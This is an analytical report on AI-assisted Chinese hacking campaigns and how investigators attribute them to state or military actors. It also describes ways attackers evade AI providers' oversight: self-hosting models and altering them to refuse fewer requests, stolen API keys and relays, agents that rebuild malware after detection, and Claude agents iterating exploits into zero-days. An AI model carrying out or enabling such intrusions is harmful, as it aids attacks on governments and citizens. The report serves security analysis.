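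The most prominent suspected victims are US agencies. On 4 December, The New York Times reported that American officials believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches involving Artex. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were "quite confident" about one breach, of an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. Some officials and experts also thought China-linked hackers had probably breached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

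The public evidence for these cases is much thinner than for Vapor Panda. It is mainly what unnamed officials told reporters, along with research that the security firm SpyCloud shared with the Times, based on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. As of 27 November, Robinson had found no agency statement confirming that Artex was used against the intelligence systems. Constantin notes that it was also unclear how serious the breaches were. The model that Artex was running is not publicly known, so the breaches cannot be counted as misuse of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

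Finding Artex on a server does not show that the hacker is Chinese, because Chinese spies, North Korean spies and criminals all use it. YAC News reports that one copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. No public report shows anyone using the backdoor, but in principle a stranger could have launched attacks from somebody else's Artex server.

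### Models the hackers run themselves

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its model through Anthropic's own service. If they had downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it themselves, Anthropic would have had no prompts to read or account to close. Hackers who run a model themselves can also alter it to refuse fewer requests.

Chinese state-affiliated groups seem to be moving in this direction. In August 2026, Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reported that, according to the Taiwanese security research firm TeamT5, these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. TeamT5's researchers couldn't always tell which model a group was using, but said that DeepSeek's were popular because they performed well and could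 be customised. The timing suggests that AI helped the groups do more, but it can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because the groups might also have hired more people or received more orders.

In September, Google said that China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This lets the hackers use the victim's computing power and makes them less exposed to outside monitoring. The victim might still notice an unexpected bill or unfamiliar software.

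However, a report that hackers "used DeepSeek" doesn't necessarily mean they hosted it. SecFlow could connect directly to DeepSeek's service or go through private relays. With the direct connection, DeepSeek would receive the prompts, but an American investigator would have trouble getting them from a company in China. A relay can hide the hacker's address from the model's provider, or it can lead to a privately hosted copy that no provider sees.

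As providers can see less of this activity, investigators have to rely on victims' networks and on hackers' mistakes. Hunt.io learned which models the two operators used because the operators had left their files open on the internet. If they had secured their servers, their victims might have seen only a rapid series of commands, with no way to tell whether a model had chosen them, let alone which one.

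## How strong is the evidence of a link to the military?

None of the company reports on AI-assisted intrusions identifies a PLA unit as the attacker. US prosecutors blamed a PLA unit for the 2017 breach of the credit reporting company Equifax, and their case is a useful benchmark.

### The Equifax benchmark

In January 2020, a federal grand jury in Atlanta charged Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei with stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), the four lived in Beijing and were members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute. One of the Cyberspace Force's research units appears to descend from that institute.

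The prosecutors published a lot of detail. The hackers ran about 9,000 queries on Equifax's systems. They used about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries to hide their location, yet most of the queries came from two Chinese network addresses that connected directly to Equifax. The prosecutors dated individual commands and tied some to specific people. Wang, for example, allegedly used a server in China between 20 and 22 July 2017 to reach a malicious script on Equifax's network and query a database. The prosecutors attached photographs of three of the defendants.

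Even so, prosecutors did not say how they knew that the four belonged to the institute. The indictment describes what three of them allegedly did and when, but Wu appears only in allegations about the group as a whole. The indictment followed a two-year investigation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The US says the Chinese military hacked Equifax. Here's how*, so investigators probably had more evidence than they published. Readers cannot check the military connection from the indictment alone.

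The AI cases fall well short of this standard. The last case in the table involves GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

| Case | Furthest level claimed in public | Main public support |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Named unit: the PLA's 54th Research Institute | Named people, dated commands, server records |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Named agencies: the MSS and the police ministry | Criminal charges against eight employees of the contractor i-Soon and two police ministry officers |
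| Salmon Typhoon | State backing | Judgement of Microsoft and OpenAI |
| GTG-1002 | State backing | Judgement of Anthropic |
| GTG-10007 | Location in China | Anthropic's account of who the operators were |

### Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon

Charcoal Typhoon is the only one of these AI cases with good public evidence about who paid the hackers. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) lists it among the names researchers use for i-Soon's activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security. It charged them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a ministry ordered the hack, and sometimes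 i-Soon stole the data first, then looked for a buyer.

The Justice Department's announcement does not mention the PLA as a customer of i-Soon, though that doesn't prove it never was one. It does list the US Defense Intelligence Agency as a victim, but military targets are weak evidence of a military employer. i-Soon went after military intelligence while selling to civilian ministries, and hackers may also have personal motives. Yin KeCheng, a freelance hacker with ties to i-Soon whose indictment became public the same day, told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military". According to the FBI, he hoped to pay for a car by selling the data.

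Neither the FBI's notice nor the announcement mentions the group's use of chatbots, so it is unclear which ministry, if either, benefited. i-Soon also sold hacking platforms and trained police ministry staff to hack on their own, so activity that looks like i-Soon's could be the work of a customer.

There is much less public evidence linking Salmon Typhoon to the military. The security company Strobes includes "PLA Navy" in a list of the group's other names but gives no source. The group has attacked American defence contractors, which is consistent with a naval sponsor but equally consistent with the MSS or a contractor. A proven naval connection would matter because the Cyberspace Force's regional bases absorbed signals-intelligence bureaus from the navy. An unsourced alias is not enough to tie the group to the military specifically, rather than just to the Chinese state.

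### GTG-1002

Anthropic has worded its attribution of GTG-1002, the campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking, in at least three ways. The original report of November 2025 called the hackers "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without qualification. Another version of Anthropic's account made this attribution with "high confidence". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

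Each wording, read literally, is weaker than the one before. But Anthropic may not have changed its mind, because its September report uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general label, including for Russian hackers whom Anthropic discusses with some confidence. The larger problem is that Anthropic doesn't explain in either the November or the September report how it reached its judgement.

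The November report contains some possible grounds for linking the operation to a state. The targets included government agencies, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, and other teams seem to have taken over the access afterwards. Anthropic also called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". But criminals hand access to one another too, usually for money, and ten months later Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as an overlap with a known group's servers, but nobody outside the company can tell.

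The critics' complaint that Anthropic published nothing others could check therefore applies to the attribution as much as to Claude's share of the work. A company can have good reasons to withhold evidence. Hackers will abandon a server once its address is published, victims may not want the attention, and the authorities may still be investigating.

These reasons do not obviously require Anthropic to withhold every technical indicator. In September 2026, it published indicators for several other groups, including a Russian espionage operation. For a Chinese network of fraudulent dating apps, it listed the domains and servers that it thought the operators controlled and gave more sensitive details directly to Apple and Google. A similar list for GTG-1002 could leave out the victims. The list wouldn't identify a responsible agency, but other investigators could check whether the servers matched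 those of a known group.

### GTG-10007

Anthropic published far more about the people behind GTG-10007. They spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. One of them had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic said only that two of the operators were students, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point attributes the operation to two undergraduates.

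The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The group also used Claude to look for flaws in security products around the clock. Agents loaded a product's software into a decompiler, which turns a finished program into more readable code. They guessed where the software might be vulnerable, wrote code to exploit the weakness, and tested and revised that code on a copy of the product in the group's own lab until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in a month.

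Some of this looks like work for a state. The group surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and tried to exploit security appliances belonging to several governments. Thirteen scheduled agents collected public material, including US military contract postings. Another program scored and summarised what they found in the style of intelligence reports and sent digests to a "distribution portal". Anthropic said the collection aligned with state intelligence priorities. The portal is the most suggestive detail because it implies that the digests had readers, but those readers could have been a government customer, the group's own members or clients it hoped to win.

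Other details suggest that the group was private. Working exploits are useful to someone who wants to sell them or to a student who wants a job in offensive security. Anthropic said that the group's hands-on efforts were "exclusively" against victims in China, and that its automated reconnaissance covered more than a dozen Chinese companies. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to break into a Chinese retailer. The police ministry might, but Anthropic reported no link to it.

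The claim about Chinese victims seems to conflict with the citizen records from Southeast Asia. Both could be true if the automated system collected those records without a person directing the intrusion, or if the records were open to anyone who found the right address. Anthropic did not explain the apparent conflict. If the claim is wrong, one of the better arguments that a private group was responsible becomes weaker.

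GTG-10007 looks most like a private group doing some work that a state would want to buy. i-Soon's habit of hacking first and selling later shows that such a group could operate without orders. Anthropic called the operation "espionage" but seems right not to have called the group state-sponsored. The group's interest in American military doctrine is not evidence that it works for the PLA, since the MSS and its contractors want the same material.

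### The clearest links to the PLA

Anthropic was more direct about the PLA in cases where nobody broke into a network. A user it calls GTG-17002 used Claude to help build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and suppressing enemy air defences. The software estimated what radars could detect, assessed how well jamming would work, ranked targets and assigned jamming flights to them. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries, major air bases and a command bunker.

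Anthropic judged from account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards that this user was a defence researcher with links to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The academy is a research body outside the Cyberspace Force, and a "link" to it could mean a job, a shared project or a contract. Anthropic gave no sign that the Cyberspace Force had commissioned or received the program. The force handles electronic warfare, so it could conceivably want such software, but planning how to jam a radar is different work from hacking a network.

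In a related case, GTG-17001, a user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thought the user was associated with a manufacturer that wanted to sell the system to the PLA Navy, which would make the user a supplier rather than a member of the armed forces.

The other direct reference to the PLA concerns a customer of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. This customer, whom Anthropic considered "likely affiliated with the PLA", loaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities.

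Anthropic did not say why it thought the user belonged to the PLA. The location of the cameras would be weak evidence, as police or state security officers might also watch the area around a military site. The Cyberspace Force's western reconnaissance base has its headquarters in Chengdu, but Chengdu is also a very large city, and one of the police officers charged in the i-Soon case was based there. The user was analysing camera footage with what seemed to be a Chinese model, which is neither hacking nor a deliberate attempt to use an American model.

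The most direct link between actual intrusions and the PLA is through Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft lists among the users of Artex, the automated attack tool. The NSA, CISA and FBI tied three companies that supply both the PLA and the MSS to a partly overlapping campaign, but the research firm Kharon noted that the agencies' advisory gave no further information about how the companies operate. Someone working for the PLA may well have used Artex, but this evidence doesn't show it.

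### How AI changes attribution

AI removes some of the clues investigators used to rely on, including the attackers' apparent skill. Investigators could once assume that a campaign that used custom tools against many victims needed a well-funded team, which often meant a state. But Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organisations using a tool that combined several AI agents.

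Malware is also becoming a less reliable clue to who is behind an attack. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a file signature from one attack might not match the next. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, an espionage group that uses AI to support its work and regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names. Investigators often establish state backing by matching a new intrusion to a known group, and such changes make that harder.

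Resellers and stolen keys hide the user from the model company. An API key is a password that lets software use a model, and whoever steals one appears to be its legitimate owner. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Moonshot sent its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, so an account's location revealed nothing about the person in Chengdu. Anthropic also found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who took it for one user could mistake several people's work for that of one hacking group.

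It can be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. As of February 2026, the US government had no systematic way to determine whether novel AI capabilities had made an attack possible, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

But prompts can reveal things that an intruder would never leave on a victim's server. Anthropic learned about one operator's internship and job interviews. In a surveillance case, a user that Anthropic identified as a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings about overseas dissidents in the government's own templates, then produced a manual on how to do it. Anthropic linked another account to a municipal cyber police unit. In the last two cases Anthropic traced the activity to a particular agency, which it has not done in its accounts of Chinese intrusions. Bureaucratic work probably reveals more about the user, because officials paste in forms,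 job titles and instructions from superiors, whereas a hacker may paste in only an error message.

In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that Chinese AI makes attacks harder to trace and stop because the companies behind it do not report criminal use of their products. Lee cites a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government. According to the Israeli security firm Dream, up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream could not determine which model the agents were using. Just Security similarly argues that GTG-1002 came to light only because the hackers used a proprietary model.

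Lee is persuasive about detection, because no American company can see or stop what a hacker does with a self-hosted model. The argument is weaker for attribution. Anthropic had GTG-1002's prompts and still named no agency. In another of Lee's examples, US investigators identified the MSS and the PLA as clients of QTFY's employer without any reported help from a model company. They had domains and a corporate employer to work with. If hackers switched to Chinese models, investigators would lose one source of evidence, but that source never tied hackers to the military.

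Investigators can sometimes see how Chinese AI is used. DeepSeek, like Moonshot, forwarded some requests to Claude, and Anthropic found that these included work for a Chinese police bureau and data from a Russian defence agency. This visibility may not last, because Anthropic is trying to stop the forwarding and the Chinese companies' customers now know about it.

### Beijing's response

China routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations, as its spokesmen did after the disclosures of February 2024 and the domain seizures of August 2026. It offers no evidence for these denials. The complaint that its accusers offer too little proof is somewhat justified for a report like the one on GTG-1002, but much less so for an indictment that gives names and dates.

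In September 2026, days after Anthropic's latest report, the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, warned of a threat to China from US AI models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

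Chen wrote that AI was drastically lowering the technical barriers to attack, much as Anthropic had just reported, but he did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. Martin notes that leaked documents, reported earlier in the year, appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support those attacks.
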